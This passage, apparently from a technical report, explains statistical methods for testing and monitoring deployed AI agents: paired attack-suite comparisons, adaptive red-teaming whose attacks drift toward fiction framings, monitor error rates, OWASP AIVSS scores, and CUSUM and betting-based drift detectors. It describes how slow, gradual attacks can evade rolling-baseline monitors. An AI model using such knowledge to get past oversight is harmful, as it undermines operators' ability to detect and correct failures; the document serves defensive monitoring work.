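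The test also limits how small a useful suite can be. If no attack stops working, at least six must start working before the p-value falls below 0.05. That is a rise of 1.5 percentage points in a suite of 400 and 6 points in a suite of 100. Dehghantanha suggests, as examples, 100 trials for each category of attack and a release rule that blocks any update that raises the unsafe action rate by more than 2 points in any category. With 100 trials, three new successes and no losses would trigger that rule, but the p-value would be 0.25. The rule could still be sensible if triggering it leads to more testing, since a second run is a small burden compared with a hijacked payment agent. But triggering it shouldn't be taken as proof that the update did harm.

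Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose a simpler statistic for comparing versions. RADE stands for risk-adjusted deployment efficiency, their framework for judging a deployed system by its costs and failures as well as its usefulness. They write the change between version t and the next as

D = Pr[gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x)],

where x is a request and g is the type of outcome that a version chooses for it, such as answering, declining, passing the case to a person or authorising an action. In practice the tester estimates D as the share of a fixed set of requests whose outcome changed. For the insurer's attacks, with success and failure as the two outcomes, D is 14/400, or 3.5%.

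D doesn't show whether an agent's behaviour got better or worse. It would be 3.5% if 12 attacks had newly failed and 2 had newly succeeded, which would be an improvement, or if seven had changed each way. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge this and treat a nonzero value as a reason to inspect the requests whose outcomes changed. They also point out that D misses changes of content within the same type of outcome, so they recommend scoring correctness separately. For example, if the old version paid a claimant £1,400 and the new one pays £14,000, D doesn't count the difference because both versions authorised a payment. The paper is conceptual and includes no tests of these ideas, but D takes little computation and works on ordinary claims as well as attacks. It could reveal, for instance, that an updated agent had stopped referring doubtful claims to staff.

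### Why one run is not enough

The studies by Mehta and Yagubyan showed that an agent's output varies from run to run, so some attacks will change result even if the insurer tests the same version twice. The paired test is still valid, because a chance success is as likely before a harmless update as after it. But the insurer can't assume that the update made all 12 attacks effective, since some may have had a modest chance of working all along.

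A single run also isn't enough to distinguish between two very different agents. In one, 8 of the 400 attacks always work and the rest never do. In the other, every attack has a 2% chance of working each time. Both would average 8 successful attacks per run. Over eight runs, the same 8 attacks would succeed against the first agent, while about 60 attacks (1 − 0.98⁸, or 15% of the 400) would succeed at least once against the second. The insurer could repair the first agent by fixing eight specific weaknesses, but that wouldn't work for the second.

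*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) shows how much a measured attack success rate can depend on the number of attempts. In a test of chat models, an attacking model wrote eight prompts for each of 26 harmful requests to try to make a second model comply. At the start of three experiments, the first prompt succeeded for 4%, 0% and 0% of the requests, while at least one of the eight succeeded for 15%, 23% and 19%. The defending model ran with its randomness turned off, so the variation came from the attacker's wording, which a real attacker can also change.

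Whether to report the average or the share of attacks that work at least once depends on what the attacker can do. Someone who can email the claims department every day gets many tries, so the share that work at least once is closer to the risk. That share rises with the number of runs, so the profile has to state how many there were. Dehghantanha recommends running several trials of each case, reporting a worst-case figure of this kind, and resetting the agent's memory between trials so that one attack can't affect the next.

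If the insurer runs 400 attacks five times each, it has 2,000 results but still only 400 attacks, and the five results from one attack tend to agree. The bootstrap is a simple way to account for this. The insurer draws 400 attacks at random from its suite, with repeats allowed, keeps all five results for each attack it draws, and calculates the rate. It repeats this a couple of thousand times and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the rates. Tava does this with 2,000 draws, keeping each request's eight attempts together. To compare two versions, the insurer would use the same drawn attacks for both.

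### Why a fixed suite of attacks ages

The paired comparison depends on reusing the same attacks, but those attacks become less representative of real ones over time. Developers fix the weaknesses that the suite exposes, sometimes by blocking a particular wording. If the suite is public, its text may end up in training data, and Hashemi Natanzi and Tang warn that models may memorise public tests and so appear more robust than they are. Attackers also change their methods. After a year, a fall from 2.0% to 0.5% could mean that the agent is safer in general or only that it resists last year's attacks better.

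Abbas and colleagues therefore recommend testing each update on both a permanent set of cases and a fresh set. When the insurer adds fresh attacks, it should run them on both the old and new versions. Otherwise, if the rate rises, the insurer won't know whether the agent got weaker or the attacks got better.

A model can write new attacks far faster than people can, and one that learns from its successes will write better ones. RATION's benchmarks, for example, include attacks from an autonomous attacking agent as well as fixed templates. But a model that learns what works may come to repeat it, and Tava's experiment measured this. In each round, the 14-billion-parameter attacking model went through two training updates that rewarded only success, and then the defending model trained on the attacks that had worked. Tava measured how varied the attacks were by converting each one into a vector,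 a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and averaging the distances between the eight attacks on the same request.

By round 12, the spread had fallen by 37% to 39% in all three runs, while the success rate of the first attempt against the original defender had risen from 0–4% to 58–85%. Attacks that presented the harmful request as fiction or a thought experiment made up 14% of successes in the first three training updates and 63% in the last three. Someone tracking only the success rate would have wrongly concluded that the tests were becoming more thorough.

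The spread rose before it fell in two of the three runs, and at round 4 one run still had more than it started with. Some of the later loss may reflect length, because the attacks grew longer, and longer texts tend to lie closer together on this measure. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, the loss was 28% to 32%. He decided to stop training after seeing results that already met his criterion, which makes the intervals look more certain than they are. All three runs also used the same 26 requests. The experiment had no comparison group, so it can't show which part of the training caused the narrowing. It covered only single messages to chat models without tools, but it does reproduce an effect reported in earlier work.

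This is enough reason for the insurer to record the variety of its generated attacks alongside their success rate. It could also keep some attacks written by people, and withhold a private set of attacks from both its developers and its attack generator.

### Counting violations in use

An agent's observed conduct is measured from traces of its real work. Dehghantanha's out-of-role action rate is the number of actions that an agent's role doesn't allow, divided by all its actions. The insurer should store the version of the rules with each count, because a stricter rule increases the number of violations even when the agent hasn't changed. It should also count blocked attempts separately from completed violations, since they call for different responses.

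The count of violations is reliable for rules that software can check exactly, such as a payment limit. Other rules need judgement, such as whether a letter revealed more than the customer was entitled to know. Monitors judge these cases, and they make mistakes. Their accuracy is described by sensitivity, the share of real violations that a monitor flags, and specificity, the share of acceptable traces that it does not flag.

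Suppose 0.1% of traces contain a violation, and the monitor has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.5%. In 100,000 traces there are 100 violations, of which it flags 90. It also flags 0.5% of the 99,900 acceptable traces, which is about 500. Only 90 of the roughly 590 flags, or about 15%, are real violations. Although the monitor is quite accurate by ordinary standards, most of its flags are false because acceptable traces outnumber violations by almost a thousand to one.

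The number of flags is therefore a poor measure of conduct. It puts the violation rate at 0.59%, about six times the true figure. It also understates changes in conduct. If the agents broke rules twice as often, flags would rise by only 15%, from about 590 to 680, and a manager could easily attribute the increase to a busy week.

In principle the insurer can correct for the errors:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

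With the figures above, this is (0.005895 − 0.005)/0.895, or 0.1%, which is the correct rate. But when violations are rare, a small error in the specificity changes the result a lot. If the insurer believed the specificity was 99.6%, it would calculate a rate of 0.21%, and at 99.4% it would get a negative number. To know the specificity to within a tenth of a percentage point, it would have to check about 19,000 acceptable traces by hand.

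It is cheaper to have staff review a random sample of the flags and report confirmed violations. This corrects for false alarms but not for missed violations, which are hard to find by sampling. Only about 10 of the 99,410 unflagged traces contain a violation, so a reviewer who read 1,000 of them would probably find none. The insurer can estimate how many violations the monitor misses by planting some, although planted violations may be easier to spot than real ones.

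The same errors affect attack tests. If a model judges the 400 attacks and wrongly marks 0.5% of the failed ones as successes, it adds about two false successes to the eight real ones. Someone should read every trace marked as a success, which is a small job in a test of this size.

### OWASP's scores

OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of common software weaknesses, has published two documents that people might mistake for a security profile. One of them, OWASP (2025), announces a Top 10 list of the kinds of risk in agentic applications. The list helps the insurer choose what to test, but it doesn't score any agent.

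The other is a scoring system called AIVSS. According to Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, version 0.8 came out on 19 March 2026. AIVSS scores one vulnerability at a time. It starts from the vulnerability's score under CVSS, the usual 0-to-10 scale for the severity of software flaws, and increases it according to what the agent around the flaw is like. The assessor gives the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of ten factors. They include whether it acts without human approval, how powerful its tools are, whether it keeps memories between sessions and whether it can modify itself. OWASP then calculates

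AIVSS = (CVSS + (10 − CVSS) × F/10 × T) × M,

where F is the sum of the ten factors. T reflects whether anyone has exploited the flaw, and runs from 0.5 for a theoretical flaw to 0.97 for a demonstrated one and 1 for a flaw under active attack. M is 1 for weak or no mitigation, 0.83 for partial and 0.67 for strong.

Suppose a flaw in the insurer's policy lookup has a CVSS score of 6.0. The claims agent might score 1 for acting without approval, 1 for taking its instructions in ordinary language, 0 for changing identity, 0 for self-modification, and 0.5 on each of the other six factors, which makes F 5. With a demonstrated exploit, the agent adds 4 × 0.5 × 0.97 = 1.94 to the score. The total is 7.9, which OWASP classes as high, whereas the CVSS score alone would be classed as medium. The combined score is useful for deciding what to repair first, and it shows that restricting the agent may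 help as much as patching the flaw.

With strong mitigation, the same flaw scores 5.3. No flaw in a strongly mitigated agent can score above 6.7, which is below the high band, however severe the flaw is. The score therefore depends heavily on the assessor's opinion of the mitigations. OWASP describes the 0.67 factor as provisional and expects to adjust it as organisations report results. It also warns that the scores only rank flaws, so nobody should average them or read much into a difference of a few tenths. Yet the formula adds up ten rough grades with equal weight, so remembering past sessions counts as much as paying money without approval.

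AIVSS doesn't use an attack success rate, so if the claims agent's rate rose from 2.0% to 4.5%, the score would stay the same unless the assessor moved the mitigations to a weaker class. The meaning of "Agentic AI Risk Score" also depends on the AIVSS version. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026), which profiles the skills (add-on packages) that people install in agents, uses version 0.5, where the score is the sum of the factors. In version 0.8, it is the amount added to one flaw's CVSS score. A profile that includes either number has to state the version.

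### What one combined score hides

A single score for each agent can hide a loss in one measure behind a gain in another, though managers of 500 agents will want such a score, if only to decide which agents to look at first. Suppose the model update that raised the attack success rate from 2.0% to 4.5% also raised the share of ordinary claims the agent handled correctly from 90% to 95%. The average of the percentages of attacks resisted and claims handled correctly would rise from 94.0 to 95.25, even though the attack success rate more than doubled.

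Averaging within security has the same problem. *SkillTester* (2026) tests skills on three groups of checks: abnormal behaviour, permission boundaries and protection of sensitive data. Its overall security score is the plain average of the three pass rates, and it labels scores from 80 to just under 100 "Caution". A skill scores 80 if it passes 80% of the checks in every group, but also if it passes every check in two groups and only 40% of those on sensitive data. The paper acknowledges that the score ignores how severe each failure is. It also publishes the three group scores, which a buyer should read instead.

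Abbas and colleagues deal with this by separating failures that can reasonably be priced, such as wasted staff time, from those that can't, such as disclosure of sensitive personal data. Priced failures go into the overall calculation. Each of the others gets its own maximum probability, and a system that exceeds any of these limits is unacceptable however well it does elsewhere. They want the limits to hold for each affected group of people as well as on average, so the insurer would have to check that its agent is no easier to hijack through a claim written in Polish than through one in English.

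Somebody still has to choose the limits, and the organisation that runs the agents benefits if they are loose. Abbas and colleagues argue that this organisation shouldn't set them alone, and that it should at least publish them with its reasons. The insurer should also set its limits before it sees the test results, because a 5% limit looks much less like a safety standard if it was chosen after the agent scored 4.5%.

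## How can a worsening trend be told from chance?

The insurer can run the same attacks on two versions of an agent to see whether an update weakened it. Usually, though, nobody knows whether or when anything has changed, so the insurer has to monitor a stream of results for a change that may never happen.

Suppose the policy engine refuses about 1% of the agents' actions for breaking minor rules, such as a rule that every letter must carry a claim number. An agent that takes 1,000 actions a day then averages about 10 denials a day, but by chance alone it will have 16 or more on about one day in twenty. So on an ordinary day, about two dozen of the 500 agents will seem at least 60% worse than usual.

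### Four kinds of change

A rise in denials can be sudden, as when a supplier replaces the model overnight, or gradual, perhaps because the agent's stored memories fill up with bad examples. It can be seasonal, because winter brings burst pipes and harder claims every year. It can also come from a change in the mix of tasks, even if the agent handles each kind of task as before.

The mix matters because some tasks lead to many more violations than others. *SafetyDrift* (2026), which tries to predict when an agent is about to break a rule, found violations in every trace of research and communication tasks, but in only 3–4% of traces of system administration and code debugging. Smaller differences are enough to mislead the insurer:

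| | Denial rate | Share of actions in spring | Share of actions in autumn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple claims | 0.5% | 80% | 40% |
| Disputed claims | 3.0% | 20% | 60% |
| Overall denial rate | | 1.0% | 2.0% |

The overall rate doubles even though the agent is no worse at either kind of claim. To remove this effect, the insurer can multiply the current denial rate for each kind of claim by that kind's share of claims in the baseline period, then add the results. This standardised rate stays at 1.0% here.

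A change in the mix of claims can also hide a worsening trend. If the denial rate rose by 40% on both kinds of claim while disputed claims fell from 20% of the work to 9%, the overall rate would still be about 1.0%. The insurer should sort claims by something the agent can't influence, such as the customer's first message. If the agent decides which claims count as disputed, a change in its judgement will look like a change in the mix.

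Seasonal change is harder to remove, because the insurer needs at least a year of data to see a yearly cycle and few agents stay the same for that long. One solution is to run the same set of test claims through each agent every week, so that neither the season nor the mix of claims can explain a change in the results.

A slow decline tends to take longer to detect than a sudden one. In tests on synthetic image data, *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) found that a slow ramp took about a quarter longer to detect. The delay can be much longer if the baseline moves too.

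### Choosing a baseline

The insurer could measure an agent during its first month and compare later measurements with that baseline. A fixed baseline goes out of date as the agent's work changes, so the insurer might prefer a rolling one, such as the average of the last 30 days.

A rolling baseline can hide a slowly worsening trend because it rises along with the denial rate. Suppose an agent's denial rate rises by 1% of itself each week, from 1.00% to 1.01% and so on. It will double in about 70 weeks. But a baseline averaged over the past 30 days is only about two weeks behind the current rate, so the agent never looks more than about 2% worse than its baseline. At 1,000 actions a day, that is a difference of about 0.2 denials a day, against a normal daily variation of about 3.

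In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) simulated five agents, built on GPT-4o mini, that asked one another questions. The right answers to some questions changed over time, so a good agent had to keep learning. The researchers reduced the group's responses in each round to one number and raised an alarm when it strayed too far from its average over a reference window. Legitimate learning caused repeated alarms when they fixed the window at rounds 100 to 300, but the number mostly stayed within its limits when they used the latest 200 rounds instead.

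In the next test, one agent was made to reply with a planted phrase instead of real answers, at a rate that rose to 75%. The rolling chart detected the change when the rate reached 75% within 10 rounds. When the rise took 800 rounds, the chart's limits shifted along with the agent's behaviour, and the chart mostly missed a lasting fall in the other agents' accuracy.

Helm and colleagues also prove that once a rolling window contains only data from after a change, the chart is no more likely to raise an alarm than if nothing had happened. The same is true of more sensitive tests that use a rolling reference. The proof assumes that rounds are independent, which Helm and colleagues acknowledge was not the case even in their simulation. They also conjecture that no monitor can both tolerate all legitimate learning and catch every slow attacker. In practice, the insurer can't rely on a rolling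 baseline alone.

Engineers in other fields use both fixed and moving references. *Q-TRACE* (2026), which looks for attacks on quantum encryption equipment, compares recent data with the original calibration and with the period just before. An attack that builds up slowly can evade the moving reference, but the fixed reference catches it eventually. *Where Does Detection Fail?* (2026), on industrial control systems, describes a rolling reference that covers 12 hours and ends an hour before the data being checked. The gap makes it less likely that data from an attack in progress will be treated as normal.

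The insurer could keep a fixed baseline for each approved version and a 30-day rolling baseline. An alarm on both suggests a recent jump, while an alarm on the fixed baseline alone suggests a slow decline or a change in the work. In the second case, somebody should look at traces before accepting the new level as normal. If staff reset the fixed baseline after every alarm, it will follow a slow decline just as the rolling one does, so the insurer also needs to limit the total change it will accept across resets.

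Some agents correct themselves after errors, which makes a change harder to see from outside. *The Blind Spot Paradox* (2026) reports this problem in classifiers that keep learning, which could adapt to a change before an outside monitor had enough evidence to raise an alarm.

### The cumulative sum test

Three days in a row with slightly more denials than usual are stronger evidence of a worsening trend than one such day, but a test that judges each day's count separately can't combine them. The cumulative sum (CUSUM) test, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, keeps a running total of the evidence across days.

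The insurer first chooses the change it wants to catch, here a rise in denials from 1% to 2% of actions. Each action then counts for or against that change, according to how much more likely its outcome is at 2% than at 1%. The logarithm of this ratio is

- ln(0.02/0.01) = +0.693 for a denial,
- ln(0.98/0.99) = −0.01015 for any other outcome.

Call the value for action t zₜ. If the rate changed at action k, the evidence for the change is zₖ + … + zₜ. Nobody knows k, so the test uses whichever starting point gives the largest sum, or zero if all the sums are negative. Every one of these sums gains the same zₜ when a new action arrives, so the test doesn't have to go back over old data. It can update a single number:

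Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ), with S₀ = 0.

The test raises an alarm when S passes a threshold b. Wang and Xie (2022), in *Sequential change-point detection*, suggest that the test is popular because the computer needs to store only one number for each stream.

In the insurer's case, one denial raises S by 0.693, and about 68 actions without a denial cancel that increase. Denials are on average 100 actions apart at a 1% rate, so S keeps falling back to zero, but at 2% they are only 50 actions apart and S climbs. S tends to rise only if the denial rate is above 1.44%. An agent whose rate rises only to 1.3% has become worse, but its S will still tend to fall, so the test may take a very long time to detect the change.

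### False alarms across the fleet

The threshold determines the detection delay and the number of false alarms. An action lowers the evidence by D₀ = 0.00312 on average when the rate is 1%, and raises it by D₁ = 0.00391 on average when the rate is 2%.

While the rate is 1%, the quantity e^S − S − D₀t has an expected change of almost exactly zero at each step, even when S is held at zero. It therefore has the same expected value at the alarm as at the start. It starts at 1, and when S reaches b it equals e^b − b − D₀t. Setting the two equal gives the expected number of actions before a false alarm. The same argument with e^−S + S − D₁t gives the delay after a rise to 2%:

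actions between false alarms ≈ (e^b − b − 1)/D₀

detection delay ≈ (b − 1 + e^−b)/D₁

For 500 agents that each take 1,000 actions a day, the results are:

| Threshold | Detection delay for one agent | Actions between false alarms for one agent | False alarms across the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | About 1,000 actions, or 1 day | About 46,000 | About 11 a day |
| 10 | About 2,300 actions, or 2.3 days | About 7.1 million | One in about 14 days |

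With a threshold of 5, a single agent would have a false alarm every six or seven weeks, which looks reasonable, but the whole fleet would produce 11 a day, and staff would probably soon stop investigating them. Raising the threshold to 10 makes false alarms about 150 times rarer and slightly more than doubles the detection delay, because the time between false alarms grows exponentially with the threshold while the delay grows roughly in proportion to it.

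These figures ignore overshoot. S rises by 0.693 at a time, so it usually passes the threshold instead of landing exactly on it. The classic formulas for sequential tests make the same simplification, as *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* (2024) explains. Allowing for overshoot would lengthen the time between false alarms by about a quarter and the delay by about 5% or less, so the table slightly overstates how often false alarms occur.

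An error in the assumed baseline rate matters far more. If an agent had 100 denials in 10,000 actions, its true rate could plausibly be from 0.8% to 1.2%. If every agent's true rate is 1.2% but the insurer runs the test as if it were 1%, the time between false alarms at threshold 10 drops from 7.1 million actions to about 190,000. The fleet then has two or three false alarms a day instead of one every two weeks. Lengthening the baseline period therefore improves the test more than fine-tuning the threshold.

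The formulas also assume that actions are independent, but agents' actions often aren't. An agent that is refused permission to send a letter may try again straight away. Eight denials in a row take S from zero past 5, so one agent retrying one faulty letter can set off the alarm. The insurer can reduce the problem by counting claims instead of actions, recording at most one denial per claim. Detection is then somewhat slower, since there are fewer claims than actions.

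The same method can allow for the mix of tasks. For a disputed claim, where the baseline denial rate is 3% of actions, the insurer tests for a rise to 6%. A denial still adds 0.693 to S, but each action that isn't denied subtracts 0.0314. For a simple claim, where the baseline rate is 0.5%, each such action subtracts 0.0050. An autumn with many disputed claims then produces more denials without pushing S towards the threshold.

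### Tests that allow constant checking

Managers tend to check a dashboard often and act when it looks bad. Ordinary significance tests don't account for these repeated checks. If the insurer tests an unchanged agent separately every day at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 79%.

Testing by betting lets an insurer check for a rising denial rate after every action while limiting the risk of a false alarm. Suppose a sceptic starts with £1 and bets against the claim that the denial rate is still 1%. Each denial doubles the sceptic's money, and every other action multiplies it by about 0.9899. If the rate really is 1%, the bet is fair because the expected balance stays the same: 0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × 0.9899 ≈ 1. The sceptic then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching £20. The insurer can therefore reject the claim as soon as the balance reaches £20, with at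 most a 5% chance of a false alarm over the whole test. The running balance is an e-process, and its value when the insurer stops is an e-value.

This simple version is bad at detecting late changes, because the sceptic loses money while nothing is wrong. After 100,000 normal actions, the logarithm of the balance has fallen by about 312. If the rate then doubled, the sceptic would need about 80,000 more actions just to get back to £1.

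*E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) solves this by starting a new £1 bet at every observation. The monitor can track either the largest balance, which gives a form of CUSUM, or the total of all balances. If it raises an alarm when the chosen figure reaches £1/α, the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/α observations. The observations don't have to be independent or follow a known distribution. The paper uses the method to detect the improvement of the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team from the points margin in each game, assuming only that no margin exceeds 80 points.

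At a threshold of 5, the guarantee is only e⁵, or about 148, actions between false alarms, although the approximation for independent actions gives 46,000. To guarantee 7.1 million actions, the insurer would need a threshold of about 15.8, which would raise the delay from 2,300 actions to about 3,800.

The guarantee still requires each bet to be fair given everything that has happened so far. If an agent usually retries after a denial, the chance of another denial straight afterwards may be 30%. A sceptic who doubles the stake at that moment isn't making a fair bet against normal behaviour, so the insurer has to either use 30% as the baseline for retries or go back to counting claims.

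Some methods are valid but too cautious to be useful for rare events. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a margin of error for a model's violation rate that holds at every sample size n at once:

√(ln(2 log₂(2n)/δ) / 2n),

where δ is the accepted chance of error. With δ at 5%, the margin after 10,000 actions is 1.8 percentage points, which is no help in telling 1% from 2%. An ordinary interval, valid for a single look, has a margin of about 0.2 points. The method is much better suited to rates near 50%, because its formula takes no account of how little a rare event varies.

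### Which agents have changed?

When several agents seem to have worsened, the insurer needs to know how many of the warnings to believe. Suppose every agent's sceptic starts again with £1 each Monday, and the insurer flags any agent whose sceptic has £20 or more at the end of the week. Even if no agent has changed, the insurer could still flag up to 25 of the 500 agents per week on average.

A false-discovery rule limits the expected share of flagged agents that haven't changed. To keep this share below 10%, the insurer ranks the 500 balances from highest to lowest and flags the top k agents, where k is the largest number for which each of them has at least £500/(0.1 × k). An agent flagged alone would need at least £5,000, while ten flagged together would each need at least £500. The threshold falls as more agents qualify because one false flag is a smaller share of a longer list. The limit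 holds even when agents go wrong together, as agents built on the same model may often do.

*Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (2025) extends this approach to continuous monitoring. Its method keeps an e-detector for every stream and applies a multiple-testing rule to all of them at each step, so the insurer wouldn't have to wait until the end of the week.

The insurer can also pool evidence from similar agents. If 100 claims agents run the same version and an update doubles the denial rate for all of them, a single CUSUM over all their actions still needs about 2,300 actions to detect the change at threshold 10. Together the agents produce that many in about half an hour, while one agent would take more than two days.

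But if only one of the 100 agents worsens, the pooled rate rises from 1% to 1.01%, and the pooled test is unlikely to detect the change. Averaging the agents' e-detectors is a compromise that keeps the same guarantee on false alarms. One changed agent has to build up 100 times as much evidence to move the average to the threshold, which takes about 1,200 more actions. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, a survey by Halme and Koivunen (2026), covers several methods between these extremes. In its simulations, the fastest method depended on how many of 100 streams had changed. The insurer doesn't know this number in advance, so it makes sense to run pooled and individual tests together, with higher thresholds to allow for the extra tests.

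Pooling also helps with baselines. An agent that takes 50 actions a week would need almost four years to reach 10,000 actions. At first, the insurer can use the baseline of similar agents instead, provided they do the same work.

### Language, dependence and betting

Counting denials detects only problems that a rule covers. If an update makes the claims agent promise customers a payment date, and no rule forbids this, the denial rate will stay at 1%. Three papers from 2026 suggest ways to monitor what agents write and how their actions depend on one another.

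Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that the insurer should analyse the whole interaction, because each prompt can depend on earlier replies, tool results and user reactions. The monitor gives each completed step a score, such as whether a reply was correct, and looks for a change in how that score behaves given what came before. This makes the retry problem part of the model of normal behaviour. Xie also recommends suspending old calibrations after an alarm, since an error rate measured before a change may no longer be right. The paper is a discussion without experiments and leaves open how to estimate normal behaviour given a long and varied history.

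*Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) handles dependence by comparing an agent's path with an explicit model of how the agent and its surroundings move from one state to the next. The method keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen limit. It requires engineers to write down such a model, which would be difficult for an agent that exchanges free text with customers.

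Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, deal with the other problem, that nobody knows in advance what to look for in the text. Their monitor works like this:

1. It studies the texts so far and guesses what may have changed, for example that more letters now promise a payment date.
2. It turns the guess into a score and places a bet before it sees the next letter.
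3. It scores the new letter and subtracts the average score of a calibration set of letters from before monitoring began. The difference, r, is the return on the bet.
4. It updates its total M to (1 + M)(1 + λr), where λ is the size of the bet, and raises an alarm when M reaches 1/α.

The monitor can change its guess at every step, and a language model can propose the guesses. Neither must use the calibration set to make them, because it could then choose features that happen to be unusual in that set and benefit from the coincidence.

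Zhou and colleagues tried the method on restaurant reviews, photographs of birds, and clinical notes that an AI system drafted at the University of California, San Francisco, where most of them work. It detected changes faster than monitors with a fixed measure, and 30 calibration examples were enough to control false alarms. But the changes they planted in the reviews and photographs involved common features, which were present in 17% to 52% of examples beforehand. If a feature appears in 1% of normal letters, a calibration set of 30 has a 74% chance of containing none. The monitor would then treat the feature as new whenever it appeared, and would count ordinary letters as evidence of a change. The insurer would need a much larger calibration set to watch for rare events.

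An alarm doesn't have to mean a decline, as the clinical notes also show. After a model update, clinicians made fewer edits to restructure the drafts or remove unnecessary text, and many of the doctors said the notes had improved. The test detected a change, but people had to judge whether it was an improvement.

The method assumes independent observations, so it doesn't solve the problem that Xie describes. Letters from different customers may be nearly independent, but successive steps in one claim won't be. An insurer that wanted to use the method now could take one letter from each claim, but it might miss a fault spread over several steps.

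### When the monitor changes

A change in the measuring instrument can also produce a trend. Suppose the insurer uses a language model as a monitor to flag letters that reveal too much, and replaces it with a newer version in May. In March the old monitor flagged 118 of 20,000 traces, or 0.59%. In June the new one flagged 190 of 20,000, or 0.95%. A chart of flags would show a 61% rise, but not whether it came from the agents or the new monitor.

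If the insurer kept the March traces, it can run the new monitor on them:

| | March traces | June traces |
|---|---|---|
| Old monitor | 118 flags | |
| New monitor | 178 flags | 190 flags |

Both monitors reviewed the same March traces, so the rise from 118 to 178 flags comes entirely from the change of monitor. Only the rise from 178 to 190 could come from the agents, and chance often produces a difference of that size, because the difference normally varies by about 19 flags. The apparent worsening was mostly or entirely an effect of the new monitor.

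This comparison is possible only if the insurer keeps the full text of a frozen set of traces, because a monitor can't score a summary as it would the original. The insurer should rescore the set every week, since a supplier may change the model behind the monitor without announcing it. It should also score the set twice with the same monitor to measure how often the scores differ between runs. Staff shouldn't use the set to tune the monitor, because the monitor would then do better on those traces than on new ones.

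A frozen set becomes outdated, just as a fixed suite of attacks does. The new monitor might treat letters from March exactly as the old one did, yet be stricter about a kind of letter that first appeared in June. The insurer can check for this by running both monitors on current traces for a few weeks before retiring the old one, which fills the empty cell in the table.

Monitors that turn text into vectors have a related weakness. Helm and colleagues calculated their vectors from all rounds of the simulation together, so later data affected the measurement of earlier rounds. They note that live use would require fixing the coordinates against a reference period, and that an attacker already active during that period could influence all of the monitor's later results.

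When the insurer replaces a monitor, it should restart any CUSUM that depends on that monitor, using the new monitor's flag rate on the frozen traces as the baseline. If the insurer kept the old baseline of 0.59% and tested for a doubling, the new monitor's rate of 0.89% would be just above the break-even rate of about 0.85%, and S would climb slowly towards an alarm even though the agents' behaviour had not changed.

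## How well have drift detectors performed?

To judge a drift detector, the insurer needs to know how often it catches a real change, how long that takes, and how often it raises a false alarm. Some recent papers on drift in agents report none of these. Şenol (2026) measured all three in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, and most of the detectors Şenol tested did badly.

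### Drift within a conversation

Şenol looked for drift within single conversations, whereas the insurer looks for it across many agents over weeks or months. In a long conversation, the context (the text a model receives with each request) fills up with the model's own earlier replies. Şenol tested whether this lowers accuracy, and whether a monitor could detect any decline without knowing the right answers.

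In his first experiment, three models attempted 48 maths problems that arrived piece by piece over four to nine messages. Each model attempted them once with its earlier replies in the context and once without. Keeping the replies cut GPT-4o-mini's final success rate from 90% to 69% and Mistral-7B's from 35% to 6%. Llama-4 Scout's rate fell from 96% to 85%, which could be due to chance.

Şenol then replayed the finished sessions as a stream that switched partway from sessions without earlier replies to sessions with them. The fall in accuracy was real, but he chose when it happened. He ran five standard detectors, including CUSUM, with thresholds that allowed false alarms in 5% of streams without a switch. The best combination of detector and measure had a detection rate of 6.7%, barely above the 5% expected from false alarms alone.

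In the second experiment, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B each had 30 conversations of 100 turns, in which they kept track of something like a budget or the stock in several warehouses. A program calculated the right answer at every turn. With the full history in the context, accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20, even when the questions never got harder. When each request contained a correct summary of the current state instead, accuracy over turns 21 to 100 was between 65% and 71%.

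A company running such a model wouldn't have the right answers, so Şenol also tracked three measures that don't need them. For GPT-4o-mini, they barely reflected the collapse:

| Measure | Start of conversation | End of conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| Stability: similar wording when the model answers again | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Coherence: no contradictions between steps | 0.54 | 0.47 |
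| Consistency: same answer when the model answers again | 0.79 | 0.64 |

A model that is wrong about the state can still reason coherently and consistently from its mistake. If the claims agent misread a policy limit at the start of a claim, it might give the same wrong figure every time someone asked.

To test the detectors on a change with known timing, Şenol went back to the conversations with correct summaries and changed the difficulty of the questions partway through. He developed alarm rules on GPT-4o-mini and applied them unchanged to Llama and Gemma, each of which had 18 conversations with a change and 12 without. CUSUM, applied to accuracy, detected 6 of the 18 changes with Llama and 1 of the 18 with Gemma within 33 turns. With Llama, a threshold on coherence raised an alarm in 11 of the 18 conversations with a change (61%) and 6 of the 12 without (50%), so an alarm was weak evidence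 of a change. With Gemma, the threshold raised an alarm in 16 of the 18 conversations with a change and 3 of the 12 without.

The monitor's design caused some of these failures. It averaged 20 turns at a time and ignored the first 20 averages, so it couldn't raise an alarm before turn 40, although some changes came at turn 34. Şenol later tried a CUSUM with the first 30 turns as a fixed baseline. With GPT-4o-mini, it detected 13 of the 18 changes and raised no alarms in the 12 stable conversations. This version still needed the right answers. When he applied it to coherence, it detected only 5 of 18 changes with GPT-4o-mini, 5 with Llama and 8 with Gemma.

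One of the five detectors never raised an alarm because its code left out part of the formula. Correcting the code didn't change the conclusions, but the error is a reason to test a detector on data with a known change before treating a lack of alarms as evidence that nothing has changed.

In the 100-turn tests, the questions changed but the models didn't, so for the insurer this would be a change in the mix of tasks. The experiments also used older, fairly small models on tasks with exact answers.

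### How much data a detector needs

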